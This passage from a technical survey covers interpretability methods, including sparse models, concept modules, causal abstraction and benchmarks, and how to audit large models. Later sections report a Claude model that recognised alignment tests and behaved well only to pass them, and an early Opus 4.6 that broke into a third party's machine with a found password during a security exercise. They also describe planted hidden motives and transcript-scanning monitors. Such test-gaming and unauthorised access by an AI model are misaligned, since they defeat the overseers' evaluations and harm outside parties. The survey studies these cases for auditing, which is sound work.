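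The researchers tested this with two four-layer models. They found the sparse model's channel for the type of quotation mark, calculated the change that would turn "double" into "single", and applied it to the dense model through the bridge. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar edit to a channel that tracks whether a line should end in a colon had a weaker effect. Both results show that a readable channel can correspond to something the dense model uses, but not that the dense model computes it by the same steps, because the training checks only hybrids with a single switch.

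Training a sparse counterpart to cover everything a frontier model does would take far too much compute. Gao and colleagues suggest training one only on a narrow but important subject, such as deception or refusal.

### Making attention sparse after training

Attribution graphs usually hold attention fixed, so they leave out why a head looked where it did. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, made this question easier by fine-tuning existing models to attend to far fewer tokens. They gave every query and key a gate that is open with probability

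σ(q · k)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A closed gate sets the attention weight to exactly zero, whereas softmax alone always leaves a small positive weight. Training reduces the expected number of open gates for as long as the prediction loss stays below a chosen limit. If the loss rises above the limit, the pressure to close gates weakens automatically.

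In GPT-2, only 0.22% of the possible connections between tokens stayed open, and in OLMo-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, 0.44% did. The loss rose only slightly, from 3.48 to about 3.50 in GPT-2 and from 2.25 to about 2.29 in OLMo-7B.

The fine-tuning made explanations much smaller. When GPT-2 had to copy a letter from earlier in a sequence, 9 heads accounted for 90% of its behaviour, compared with 61 before the fine-tuning. Across all the tasks, circuits needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5 to 97 times fewer connections. The researchers also used a cross-layer transcoder to trace how the model completed "The opposite of 'large' is". Five heads carried most of the influence from "large" to "small", compared with more than forty in the original model. With so few heads, they could work out what each one was responding to, and found that features for both "opposite" and "large" made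 the token "large" attract attention.

Of the approaches that remove connections, this one comes closest to producing a usable model, because it starts from an existing model and loses little performance. However, the OLMo experiments used sequences of only 512 tokens, and the detailed tracing covers only GPT-2 because training a transcoder for OLMo was too expensive. Fine-tuning also produces a new model, so explaining it gives little information about the original. The explanation would apply to the model in use only if the developer deployed the sparse version instead.

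### A language model with known units

Researchers can rarely tell whether a dictionary has found a model's real units, because nobody knows what those units are. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) built a small language model with known units, so that a dictionary's results can be checked against them. They trained it on children's stories written by GPT-4. The model has five layers, each with 8,192 MLP neurons, and only the 8 most active neurons in each layer run for each token. Every MLP output is therefore a sum of eight known vectors.

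A language model tested whether the neurons were readable by describing each of 100 neurons and then using the description to pick out new texts that activated it. It was right 86.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its accuracy was 60.5% for a dense model with equally good predictions and 66.7% for a dense model of the same width, so width alone explains little of the gain. A typical prediction needed a circuit of about 12 neurons. The more readable model had to be wider than the dense model with equally good predictions, which had only 1,024 neurons per layer.

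The researchers then trained an SAE and a transcoder on one layer. Both had 8,192 latents with 8 active, matching the layer's true numbers of total and active neurons. The SAE's normalised reconstruction error was only 0.038, yet the cosine similarity between a true neuron's output vector and the closest SAE latent averaged just 0.47, compared with 0.71 for the transcoder. This is troubling for SAEs because their central assumption, that the layer's output is a sparse sum of fixed directions, is exactly true here. The transcoder probably did better because it had to reproduce what the layer computes, not just its output.

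In a second experiment, a dense layer with an eighth as many neurons was trained to imitate the sparse one. About 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80% of a typical dense neuron's activity. One dense neuron combined four unrelated patterns, including parts of the body and expressions of time. This is an example of the arbitrary packing that Cammarata doubts is common. But the dense layer was trained only to imitate the sparse one under heavy compression, so ordinary training may not produce the same arrangement.

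Korznikov and colleagues acknowledge that their model learned mostly surface patterns and simple story conventions. Their measurements suggest that sparsity could be practical at larger sizes, because within the range they tested, cutting the active neurons from 64 to 8 required a layer only about 2.3 times as wide for the same loss. Mixture-of-experts models already provide extra width with little extra computation, but they choose neurons in large groups. Kimi K2 runs about 2% of its expert neurons for each token, while Korznikov and colleagues' model runs 0.1% of its neurons and selects each one individually.

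### A layer of named concepts

Guide Labs, an interpretability company, leaves the inside of the transformer alone and changes what happens just before the output. Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025), in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, describe a concept module between the last layer and the unembedding matrix. From the final vector h, the module calculates an activation between 0 and 1 for each known concept, which has a label that people can read, and for a much larger number of discovered concepts, which do not. Every concept also has a learned vector. The module multiplies each vector by its activation and adds the results:

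h̄ = Σ kᵢKᵢ + Σ uⱼUⱼ

where k and K belong to the known concepts and u and U to the discovered ones. The output layer then receives h̄ instead of h.

The labels come from Atlas, a system that Guide Labs built to annotate its training text with over 33,000 concepts. Atlas marks which concepts appear in a chunk of text but not at which token. Four losses train the model:

- The token loss is the usual penalty for wrong predictions, now based on h̄.
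- The presence loss compares the module with the labels. If "legal" has activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 at three tokens, the probability that it appears at least once is 1 − (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.93, which should be near 1 if Atlas marked the chunk as legal.
- The independence loss penalises correlation between the known and discovered parts, so that the discovered part does not duplicate the labels.
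- The reconstruction loss trains the discovered part to supply whatever the correct known concepts leave out of h.

Because the output layer is linear, each logit is a sum with one term per concept. Each term is the concept's activation times the dot product of the concept's vector and the output token's vector. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) adds a third part to h̄, a residual that contains whatever the other two parts leave out. The table shows how the logit for "Paris" might break down.

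| Part | Activation | Dot product with "Paris" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known concept: France | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Known concept: cooking | 0.1 | −1.0 | −0.1 |
| A discovered concept | 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Residual | | | 0.5 |
| Total | | | 3.0 |

Setting the France activation to zero would lower the logit to exactly 1.2. No method for models that are already trained gives such a precise answer, but this answer covers only the last step, not how the earlier layers produced the France activation. For the question about Dallas, the module could show a concept for Austin without showing that the model had used Texas as an intermediate step. Ismail and colleagues use integrated gradients to trace concepts back to the prompt. This shows which words mattered but not what the layers did with them.

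Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* reports results for the full-size version, Steerling-8B. It is a diffusion model, which learns by filling in masked tokens rather than always predicting the next one. The company trained it on 1.35 trillion tokens, and its average benchmark score was within about 10% of the average for open models of similar size, which had used 2 to 16 times as much compute. Because of that difference in compute, it is impossible to say how much of the gap comes from the concept module. Ismail and colleagues tested the module's effect more directly by comparing smaller models with and without it, trained on the same data. Their average scores on five benchmarks were nearly the same throughout training.

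### Ways around the labels

The formulas allow the model to put information where nobody can read it. The reconstruction loss explicitly trains the discovered concepts to capture everything the labels miss, and someone still has to work out what each discovered concept means, as with the latents of an SAE. The residual could hold even more unreadable information. If it is h minus the other two parts, then h̄ equals h, and the output layer receives the same vector as in an ordinary model. The contributions would still add up exactly, even if the concepts explained very little.

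Ismail and colleagues at Guide Labs found that the concept module and the residual became more independent of each other as models grew. At every model size, probes detected the labelled concepts better from the concept module than from the residual. Guide Labs later reported that the share of each prediction passing through concepts rises with training compute.

These checks are relevant, but the first two mainly cover information that has a label. A model that learned to recognise when it was being tested could store that information in the discovered part or the residual, and the probes would not test for it if it was not among the 33,000 concepts. The share passing through concepts is more informative if it separates known concepts from discovered ones. A stronger test would delete the discovered part and the residual in turn and measure how much worse the predictions became.

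### The claim that larger models are easier to interpret

Guide Labs says that, under its recipe, interpretability improves as models grow. It trained two families of models, one of them ordinary next-token predictors, over three orders of magnitude of compute, and measured four things:

- how accurately the module detects the labelled concepts
- how separate the known and discovered parts are
- how much of the prediction passes through concepts
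- how well the words that each concept promotes match its label

All four improved with compute. The first two depended mainly on the number of parameters, and the last on the amount of training data. The company fitted curves to the smaller models' results and used them to predict the results for Steerling-8B. Three of the four predictions were close, but the model's known and discovered parts were more separate than predicted.

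The successful predictions are evidence that the trends hold up to 8 billion parameters, but Kimi K3 is 350 times as large. The trends also depend on the measure. In December 2025, Ismail and colleagues reported that concept detection "stays flat across model sizes", measured by how well the module ranks text with a concept above text without it. The later improvement is in the concept loss, a different measure.

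These four measures also miss part of what most people would mean by interpretability. The list of 33,000 concepts stays fixed as the model grows. A larger model should be better at recognising those concepts, just as it is better at most classification tasks, but it also learns more that is not on the list. None of the four measures covers the computation in the layers below the module, which contain about 96% of Steerling-8B's parameters and, by the company's estimate, would contain over 99% at frontier scale.

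These figures, the concept list, the annotations and the measures all come from Guide Labs. An independent test could use concepts the company did not choose, and check whether the module helps people predict what the model will do on new prompts. If larger models also did better on that test, the claim would be much stronger.

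## Testing whether an explanation is true of the model

A label, an attribution graph or a module of named concepts is a claim about what the model computes. The claim can be false even if it sounds plausible or comes with an accurate reconstruction. Researchers usually test it by changing an activation and checking whether the output changes as the explanation predicts.

### Three interventions on two neurons

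Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, use a network small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs, p and q, each 1 for true or 0 for false, and it should answer "true" only if both are true. It computes

h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q

h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

output = h₁ + h₂ − 1.8

and answers "true" if the output is above zero. Suppose someone claims that the first neuron represents p. This is a reasonable guess, since p has by far the larger weight in h₁.

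| Inputs | Intervention | Neurons | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p false, q true | none | (−0.34, 0.94) | −1.20 | false |
| both true | none | (0.60, 1.28) | 0.08 | true |
| both true | ablation: set the first neuron to 0 | (0, 1.28) | −0.52 | false |
| p false, q true | steering: set the first neuron to 1.34 | (1.34, 0.94) | 0.48 | true |
| p false, q true | patching: copy the first neuron from the run with both true | (0.60, 0.94) | −0.26 | false |

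Ablation replaces a unit's activation with zero or its average. Here it changes the answer from true to false, as the claim predicts. But ablating the second neuron has the same effect, as would ablating anything else the network needed for this answer. Ablation therefore shows that a unit matters, but not what it represents.

Steering sets an activation to a value the researcher chooses. Setting the first neuron to 1.34 makes the network answer "true", as if p had become true, so the claim passes again. However, none of the four possible inputs raises this neuron above 0.94. Steering shows what a unit can cause, which may differ from what it does in normal use.

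Activation patching copies an activation from a run on another input into the current run. If the first neuron represented p, copying its activation from a run where p is true should change the output to "true", but the output is still "false". The claim that this neuron represents p fails this test, though it passed the other two.

Patching can create unnatural activations. Both 0.60 and 0.94 are natural values, but no input produces them together. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) deals with this problem. It divides an activation into one subspace for each variable in the explanation and another for activity that normally has no effect on behaviour. An unnatural mixture could make that activity affect behaviour, and a researcher could mistake the result for the model's usual mechanism.

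Ablation can also miss units that matter, because a model may have a backup pathway. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku's shortcut from Dallas to Austin might still supply the answer after someone removed the route through Texas. Korznikov and colleagues measured a similar effect in their small language model with known units. They found 11 neurons that complete "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to" with "eat". The word kept 95% of its original probability when they set all other neurons to zero, and 20% when they set only those 11 to zero, so other neurons can partly replace the 11.

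### Swapping a direction

The claim about the first neuron was nearly right. The network does represent p, but along the direction (0.94, 0.34), which involves both neurons. Patching whole neurons assumes, as *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) points out, that a variable is located in a particular set of them. Geiger and colleagues' method, distributed alignment search (DAS), drops this assumption by learning which directions to swap. If b is the activation on the base input and s the activation on the source input, the new activation is

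b′ = b + R(Rᵀs − Rᵀb)

The columns of R are directions of length 1 at right angles to one another. Rᵀ reads an activation's coordinates along them. The formula replaces the base's coordinates with the source's and leaves everything at right angles to those directions unchanged. For p, R is the single column (0.94, 0.34). The base activation (−0.34, 0.94) has a reading of 0, and the source activation (0.60, 1.28) has a reading of 1, so

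b′ = (−0.34, 0.94) + (0.94, 0.34) × (1 − 0) = (0.60, 1.28)

The output is now 0.08 and the answer is "true", as the explanation predicts. The new activation is also natural, since the network produces it whenever both inputs are true.

The theory behind this test is causal abstraction. A researcher writes the explanation as an algorithm with named variables. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if changing a variable in the algorithm always gives the same answer as changing the matching part of the network. Real models rarely match perfectly, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the two answers agree. To find R, DAS takes many pairs of inputs and uses the algorithm to calculate the expected answer after each swap. It then adjusts R by gradient descent, leaving the network's own parameters fixed, until the network gives the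 expected answers as often as possible.

A false explanation can still score a high accuracy. The two-neuron network has 16 pairs of base and source inputs, and swapping the right direction gives the predicted answer for all of them. Copying the first neuron gives it for 15, or 94%, although the claim about that neuron is false. Most of the predictions are easy to get right because the swap should leave the answer unchanged. Only four pairs should produce a new answer, and copying the neuron fails on one of them. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) warn in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, that careless sampling of input pairs can leave out the cases that matter.

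A related method, causal scrubbing, tests the opposite prediction. Researchers replace activations in ways that should preserve the model's behaviour if the explanation is true (Asiaee, 2026, *Certified Interventional Fidelity*). For the two-neuron network, they could replace the reading for p with the reading from any other input that has the same p.

### From small networks to Alpaca

Geiger and colleagues first applied DAS to a small network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects either both match or both differ, written (w = x) = (y = z). They proposed that the network computes each equality separately and then compares the results. DAS found subspaces with 100% accuracy for this algorithm, while a search through groups of neurons reached 60%. They then tried to find the identity of w inside the subspace for "w = x". Accuracy was 51%, about chance, so the subspace seems to represent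 the relation itself.

The result was different for BERT, a language model, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, such as "a man is in a car" from "a man is in a taxi". A subspace meant to represent whether the first word entails the second again reached 100%. But this subspace split almost perfectly into two smaller ones, each holding the identity of one word. The label "entailment" was therefore misleading even though it passed the test, because the subspace held only the identities of the two words, from which a later step could work out the relation.

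In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) applied an extended version of the method to Alpaca, a chat model with 7 billion parameters. Their version also learned how many dimensions each variable needs. They prompted Alpaca to say yes only if a price was between two amounts, such as $1.30 and $8.55, and it answered correctly 85% of the time. They compared four algorithms that would all solve the task.

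| Proposed intermediate variable | Best accuracy after swaps | Accuracy with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the price is above the lower limit | at least 85% | about 50% |
| Whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper one | at least 85% | about 50% |
| The midpoint between the limits | about 72% | about 60% |
| Both limits stored as one interval | about 72% | about 60% |

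These results favour the limit checks, and this was an important advance over work on networks trained for a single task. But the two rejected algorithms also scored higher than a random rotation, so there is no natural accuracy threshold for accepting an algorithm. The first two algorithms both pass because the first is an incomplete version of the second.

Feucht and colleagues later applied DAS to Llama 3.1 8B's reasoning about months and weekdays, and *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) used it to compare how models handle grammar across languages. Size is not the main obstacle to learning the rotation. A full rotation has 16.8 million numbers for Alpaca and would have about 51 million for one layer of Kimi K2, or 0.7 million if restricted to 100 directions, all far fewer than a million-latent dictionary needs.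 However, each DAS experiment tests only one algorithm, which someone must first propose.

### The non-linear representation dilemma

DAS allows only rotations, so every variable has to occupy a flat subspace. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this, and a model could represent a variable in a more complicated way. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map is unrestricted, any algorithm for a task fits any network that performs the task, under fairly weak assumptions. The main two are that, at every layer, different inputs produce different activations and every possible answer can be reached from some activation. A flexible enough map can then work like a lookup table. For each activation, it supplies the value the proposed algorithm's variable would have, and for each swap, it supplies an activation that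 produces the required answer. All the swaps succeed because the map carries out the algorithm, whether or not the network does.

The researchers also showed that such maps can be learned in practice. They gave Pythia language models text such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should end with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records the order of the names. With a small reversible neural network as the map, accuracy on held-out examples reached 100% even for language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. With a rotation as the map, accuracy was close to perfect only for the fully trained model with 410 million parameters.

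The permitted maps are therefore part of the claim. A random model fails the claim that the model represents the order of the names in a flat subspace and that swapping that subspace changes the answer, whereas almost any model satisfies the claim that some map makes the swap work. The theorem proves that a suitable map exists but doesn't show that it can be learned from limited data. In one of Sutter and colleagues' experiments with a small network, even the flexible map stayed near 50%, apparently because the map was too small.

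One response is to keep the restriction to flat subspaces until there is a reason to drop it. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) noted that nobody had yet found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model. The weekday circle does not count, because it lies in a plane that a rotation can isolate. But researchers have searched mostly with linear tools, which could not have found such a variable, so the lack of an example is fairly weak evidence that none exists.

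The dilemma also makes progress harder to judge. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report on a competition in which two non-linear variants of DAS beat the original. On Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy averaged over layers rose from 58% to 70% for the country a city is in, and from 75% to 84% for its continent. The variants may describe Llama better, or their added non-linearity may have learned the variable itself. Arad and colleagues raise this concern and call for more controls. An obvious control would be to train the same variants on a copy of Llama with random weights.

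Rotations also need controls, because a search for them can succeed even on a random network. Geiger and colleagues found that DAS could not align an algorithm with small random networks, but it began to succeed when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. A trivial algorithm can also score well. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025), an algorithm that put all the inputs into one intermediate variable was perfectly accurate at every layer of GPT-2 small, though it gave almost no information about the steps in between. More than one substantial algorithm may also fit, so a researcher who tests only one cannot rule out the others. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examines this problem.

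### Good labels for random models

Labels for SAE latents need the same control. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they replaced with random numbers of the same average and spread. A language model labelled 100 latents from each SAE, then judged from each label alone whether the tokens highlighted in new text were the ones that activated the latent.

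For the larger models, labels for the random copies scored about as well as labels for the trained models, and the reconstruction measures were often similar too. In another control, the researchers gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, and the scores fell nearly to chance. The random copies scored higher than this control because their weights still turn the same token into similar vectors each time. An SAE can therefore find a latent for the word "cat" in a random copy, and the label "the word cat" is accurate.

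A measure of how many different tokens activate a latent did distinguish the trained models from the random copies. In the random copies, most latents at every depth responded to only one or a few tokens, while in the trained models latents became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. So a high label score shows that the label fits the latent, but gives little evidence that the latent reflects anything the model learned. The difference between the trained model's score and the random copy's score would be more informative than either score alone.

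### What the benchmarks found

SAEBench, a set of tests from 2025, compares SAEs with one another. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) compares different types of method on the same tasks, and its creators keep some of the test data private. Its first part tests how well a method finds the connections between a model's components that form the circuit for a task. The method ranks the connections, and the benchmark keeps the top 0.1%, then larger shares up to the whole model, and measures how closely each circuit matches the model's preference for the right answer. The table shows results for the task with two names. The scores for GPT-2 and Qwen are the average mismatch, so lower is better. The last column uses a model that Mueller and colleagues trained to contain a known circuit, and its score is the chance that a true connection ranks above a false one.

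| Method | Runs of the model | GPT-2 Small | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | none | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching of each connection | one per connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| Gradient estimate | a fixed small number | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients over inputs | about 5 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.71 |
| Integrated gradients over activations | about 5 per layer | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.81 |

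Exact patching did worse than its approximations on Qwen, and worse than a random ranking on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest this may be because exact patching is so slow that they had to use fewer examples, and because it measures each connection alone, which may not predict what happens when many are cut together. In the later competition, no entry won on every measure, but entrants improved some scores by averaging several methods, or by discarding connections whose estimated effect changed sign between samples of the data.

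The second part of the benchmark tests whether a method can isolate a variable. For example, the correct answer to one multiple-choice question is the second option, B, and the correct answer to a source question with options W to Z is the fourth, Z. The swap should make the model answer D if the method has isolated the correct option's position, or Z if it has isolated the answer's letter. The table gives accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

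| What the swap replaces | Country of a city | Position of the right option | Carried digit in a sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace found by DAS | 58% (64%) | 77% (91%) | 54% (65%) |
| Selected coordinates of the vector | 53% (59%) | 66% (73%) | 47% (58%) |
| Selected SAE latents | 50% (57%) | 58% (65%) | 38% (55%) |
| The whole vector | 47% (53%) | 46% (68%) | 35% (45%) |

DAS led on most variables, as expected, because it builds its directions for the variable being tested. The other two selective methods used the same training examples but could only choose among existing units. More surprisingly, choosing among SAE latents worked worse in all three columns than choosing among individual coordinates of the residual stream, even though those coordinates are not expected to have meanings of their own. This agrees with the earlier finding that probes beat SAEs when researchers already know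 what they are looking for.

Copying the whole vector, a simple baseline, transferred the final answer letter perfectly at Llama's best layer, as did DAS. DAS was more useful where the vector held several variables and the test required changing only one. For the carried digit in Gemma 2 2B, however, the best accuracy with DAS was 35%, compared with 43% for selected coordinates and 44% for SAE latents.

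No method isolated the carried digit well. If Llama carried digits as people do, replacing the carry in 17 + 25 with the carry from 30 + 47, which is zero, should give 32. Such predictions held at most 65% of the time. Feucht and colleagues' evidence that Llama adds on several number circles at once suggests that it doesn't carry digits as people do. The accuracy alone cannot show this, because failing to find the right subspace would produce the same result.

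### Models with planted answers

Researchers can test an explanation against a known answer by planting that answer in the model. The audit of a Claude model with a hidden motive did this, as did the tests on models that kept a secret word. Methods that read activations performed best on most of these tests, but simpler methods were competitive.

These tests show whether a method finds a behaviour that researchers trained into the model. The researchers do not know how the model produces that behaviour, so a method could correctly identify the hidden motive and still describe the wrong mechanism. Fine-tuning may also leave traces that are easier to find than those of a behaviour the model acquired gradually.

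Stricter tests are possible on models with known internal parts, such as MIB's model with a built-in circuit and Korznikov and colleagues' model with known neurons. On the second model, transcoders still outperformed SAEs when the researchers changed the number of active latents, retrained from different random seeds, or used the BatchTopK and Matryoshka designs. All of these models are small, so a method could rank well on them and still fail on a model trained on a large part of the internet.

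### Testing a larger model

With 64 attention heads and one MLP or expert block in each of 61 layers, Kimi K2 has about

65² × (61 × 60 / 2) ≈ 7.7 million

connections between components in different layers. At Goodfire's recording speed of 14,000 tokens per second on one node, patching each connection once for a single 20-token prompt would take about three hours. Ten nodes could do this for 1,000 prompts in 13 days. Testing every pair of connections, as one would need to do to find all two-way backups, would take the same ten nodes about 135 years for one prompt. Treating each expert as a separate component would raise these numbers further.

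Gradient methods avoid most of this work, and MIB's results suggest that they choose good circuits in models of up to 8 billion parameters. But exact patching was too slow to run on the larger models in the benchmark, so the gradient results for those models could not be compared with exact ones. Gradients can also miss units that a large change switches on or off, like the latents near the cutoff in attribution graphs. Rerunning the model for the highest-ranked connections catches false positives among them, but not important connections that the gradient ranked too low.

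Single components may also matter less in larger models. *How Alignment Routes* (2026) compared a smaller and a larger model from each of four families, the largest with 72 billion parameters. In every pair, the largest effect of intervening on a single attention head was smaller in the larger model. Swapping activations between inputs remained informative in all the models. An auditor who ablates heads one at a time could therefore conclude that a large model has no mechanism for a behaviour when the mechanism is spread over many heads.

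More possible tests also mean more chances to find a good result by luck. Wu and colleagues reported the best of three random seeds for each experiment, and the figures in brackets for MIB are the best over all layers. Someone who tries hundreds of layers, positions and algorithms on a trillion-parameter model will find some high scores even if none of the explanations is right. Testing on inputs held out until the end guards against this. Asiaee proposes statistical tests that remain valid even if researchers choose each new intervention after seeing earlier results.

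MIB tests variables only on inputs that the model answers correctly, so an explanation could pass every swap and still fail to predict when the model will go wrong. Testing that would require an algorithm that also reproduces the model's errors, as the bracket-counting circuit did in the weight-sparse model.

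## Whether one framework can cover a very large model

"One framework" could mean that a single kind of unit describes everything in a model, so the same list of features can be used for recording, tracing, labelling and testing. It could also mean a system that applies different methods to the same recordings and evaluates them with the same tests.

The first idea drew many researchers to sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) write that their Google DeepMind team saw SAEs as a possible path to an interpretable representation of any activation. So far, every candidate for a universal unit has failed somewhere. Neurons exist only inside MLP blocks. SAE latents change with the random seed and split the model's circular representation of weekdays into pieces. Transcoders don't explain why an attention head attended to particular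 positions, and the Jacobian lens (J-lens) returns only single words. These candidates fail in different places, which is a reason to try the second idea.

### What the methods would share

Methods can exchange results if every unit supports two operations. The first reads the unit's strength a from an activation x. The second changes that strength to a new value:

x′ = x + (a_new − a) d

where d is the direction that the unit adds to the residual stream. Most of the units in earlier sections already fit this pattern.

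| Unit | How to read it | How to change it |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | Its activation in the MLP block | Add a multiple of its column of W₂ |
| SAE latent | The encoder | Add a multiple of its decoder direction |
| Subspace found by distributed alignment search | Coordinates along the learned directions | Replace the coordinates |
| J-lens direction | The score of its word | Swap the components along two words' directions |
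| Natural language autoencoder (NLA) description | The text | Edit the text, reconstruct both versions and add the difference |

With a common interface, researchers can replace one method and keep the rest. For example, Anthropic offers the J++ lens as a drop-in replacement for the J-lens. Researchers can also use evidence from one kind of unit to interpret another. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons using the passages that activated each neuron most, its automated description and its J-lens reading.

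Every recording needs to be labelled with the exact version of the model, the layer, and the token's position and source. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a real organisation's computer during a security test in January 2026. Anyone who investigated that event using the released model would be studying different parameters.

The system should also store what each method fails to explain. If x̂ is a dictionary's reconstruction and r the remainder, then x = x̂ + r, and any linear probe w splits the same way:

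w · x = w · x̂ + w · r

Suppose an activation is x = (3, 1) and the dictionary reconstructs it as (3, 0). The remainder, (0, 1), has only 10% of the squared length. A probe with weights (0.2, 1) gives 1.6 on the full activation, with 0.6 coming from the reconstruction and 1.0 from the remainder. The dictionary therefore accounts for 90% of the activation's squared length but less than 40% of the probe's output. A single score for the dictionary would hide that difference, so the system should recalculate the remainder's share for each question.

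Chris Olah of Anthropic has warned that a large fraction of a network may be "effectively unobservable dark matter", according to Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*. Keeping the unexplained remainder in an analysis shows when an answer depends on it, though the remainder stays just as hard to understand.

### From millions of transcripts to one token

Applying every method to every token would take more compute than any laboratory has, so the system needs several levels of detail. A probe needs only one dot product per reading and can run on every token. The J-lens can then examine whatever the probe flags. An NLA generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so it is practical only at chosen positions, and an attribution graph is practical only for a handful of outputs.

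Anthropic has already run a two-stage search like this on text alone. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the company looked for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The first stage scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. It flagged 9.2 million, or 1.9%, which Claude then reviewed in the second stage. Writing one NLA description per transcript would take about 240 billion generated tokens for the full set and 4.6 billion for the flagged transcripts. The smaller job is still large, but feasible for a company of Anthropic's size.

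The scan found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others of similar or worse severity. Finding the four known incidents is a useful but weak check on the search. A scan that detects each incident with probability c finds all four with probability c⁴, so a scan that misses one incident in five would still pass this check 41% of the time. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed a set of runs with internet access, including the one that contained the fourth incident.

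A search that used activations would have the same weakness. Later stages can correct the probe's false alarms, but they never process the transcripts it didn't flag. Running the later stages on a small random sample of unflagged transcripts would give an estimate of how many relevant ones the probe misses.

### Following one question through

Auditors often need to know whether a model believed it was being tested, because a model that recognises tests may behave well only during them. Before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour in the company's alignment tests unexpectedly fell to 0%. According to Nanda and colleagues, the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them.

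The five jobs apply to this question as follows:

1. Record activations from the tests and from ordinary conversations on similar subjects.
2. Choose a unit. The simplest is a difference between two activations, v = h_test − h_ordinary, taken from a pair of prompts that differ only in whether the situation looks like a test.
3. Trace which parts of the prompt raise the reading along v. An implausible company name might do so, for example.
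4. Have an NLA describe the activations with the highest readings, to see whether the descriptions mention a test or something that merely accompanies tests.
5. Subtract a multiple of v while the model runs, h′ = h − αv, and see whether its behaviour changes.

Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a vector of this kind, made from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8%. The vector only partly suppressed the model's awareness of the test, so the rate might be different if the model had no suspicion at all.

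The number could also be too high. Nanda and colleagues say a core difficulty is verifying that such a change comes from test awareness and not from a side effect of the intervention. One control is to subtract a random vector of the same length. Suppose 80 of 1,000 conversations go wrong after subtracting v, and 30 after subtracting the random vector. Then only about 50 of the 80 are evidence about test awareness. A second control is to make the prompts more realistic instead of changing the activations. If this lowers the reading along v and brings out the same misbehaviour, the original result is much less likely to be a side effect of subtracting v.

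#### When "a test" is the wrong concept

The attack by the early version of Opus 4.6 shows how a system could answer this question correctly and still mislead an investigator. The model was working on a capture-the-flag challenge, a security exercise that required it to break into a target and retrieve data. It had been wrongly told that it had no internet access. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'* reports that the model accidentally made its target unreachable, tried eight times to exit the task, and then found a third party's machine on the internet. It used a password from a file there to gain administrator access.

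Anthropic later questioned the model about what this machine was.

| What the model might believe about the machine | Is the model being tested? | Is the machine part of the test? | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone built it for the exercise | Yes | Yes | 79% |
| It is a real machine, included in the exercise | Yes | Yes | 21% |
| It belongs to an unrelated third party | Yes | No | 0% |

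The third row describes the actual situation. In all three rows the model is being tested and could know it, so the reading along v might be equally high in each. Investigators would also need a unit for the third column. They could find one using pairs of prompts that describe the same exercise and differ only in who owns the machine. Swapping that unit between runs should change whether the model goes ahead with the attack.

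The evidence SC Media reports comes from the model's text. Only 1% of the blocks of written reasoning mentioned the possibility of a third party, and those blocks were clustered around one point in the run. This fits the model's later answers. But a model can leave a thought out of its written reasoning, and its later answers may be a reconstruction. Activations recorded just before the attack would help show whether the model was considering a third party. Recording at the clustered blocks would also test the third-party unit, which should be active there if it works.

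### How the losses multiply

Suppose four stages of the system each handle 90% of cases correctly: finding the relevant transcripts, splitting activations into units, tracing the computation and describing it in words. If their failures are independent, the share of cases that survive all four is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66

| Stage | Cases left out of 1,000 | Lost at this stage |
|---|---|---|
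| Find the transcript | 900 | 100 |
| Choose units | 810 | 90 |
| Trace | 729 | 81 |
| Describe | 656 | 73 |

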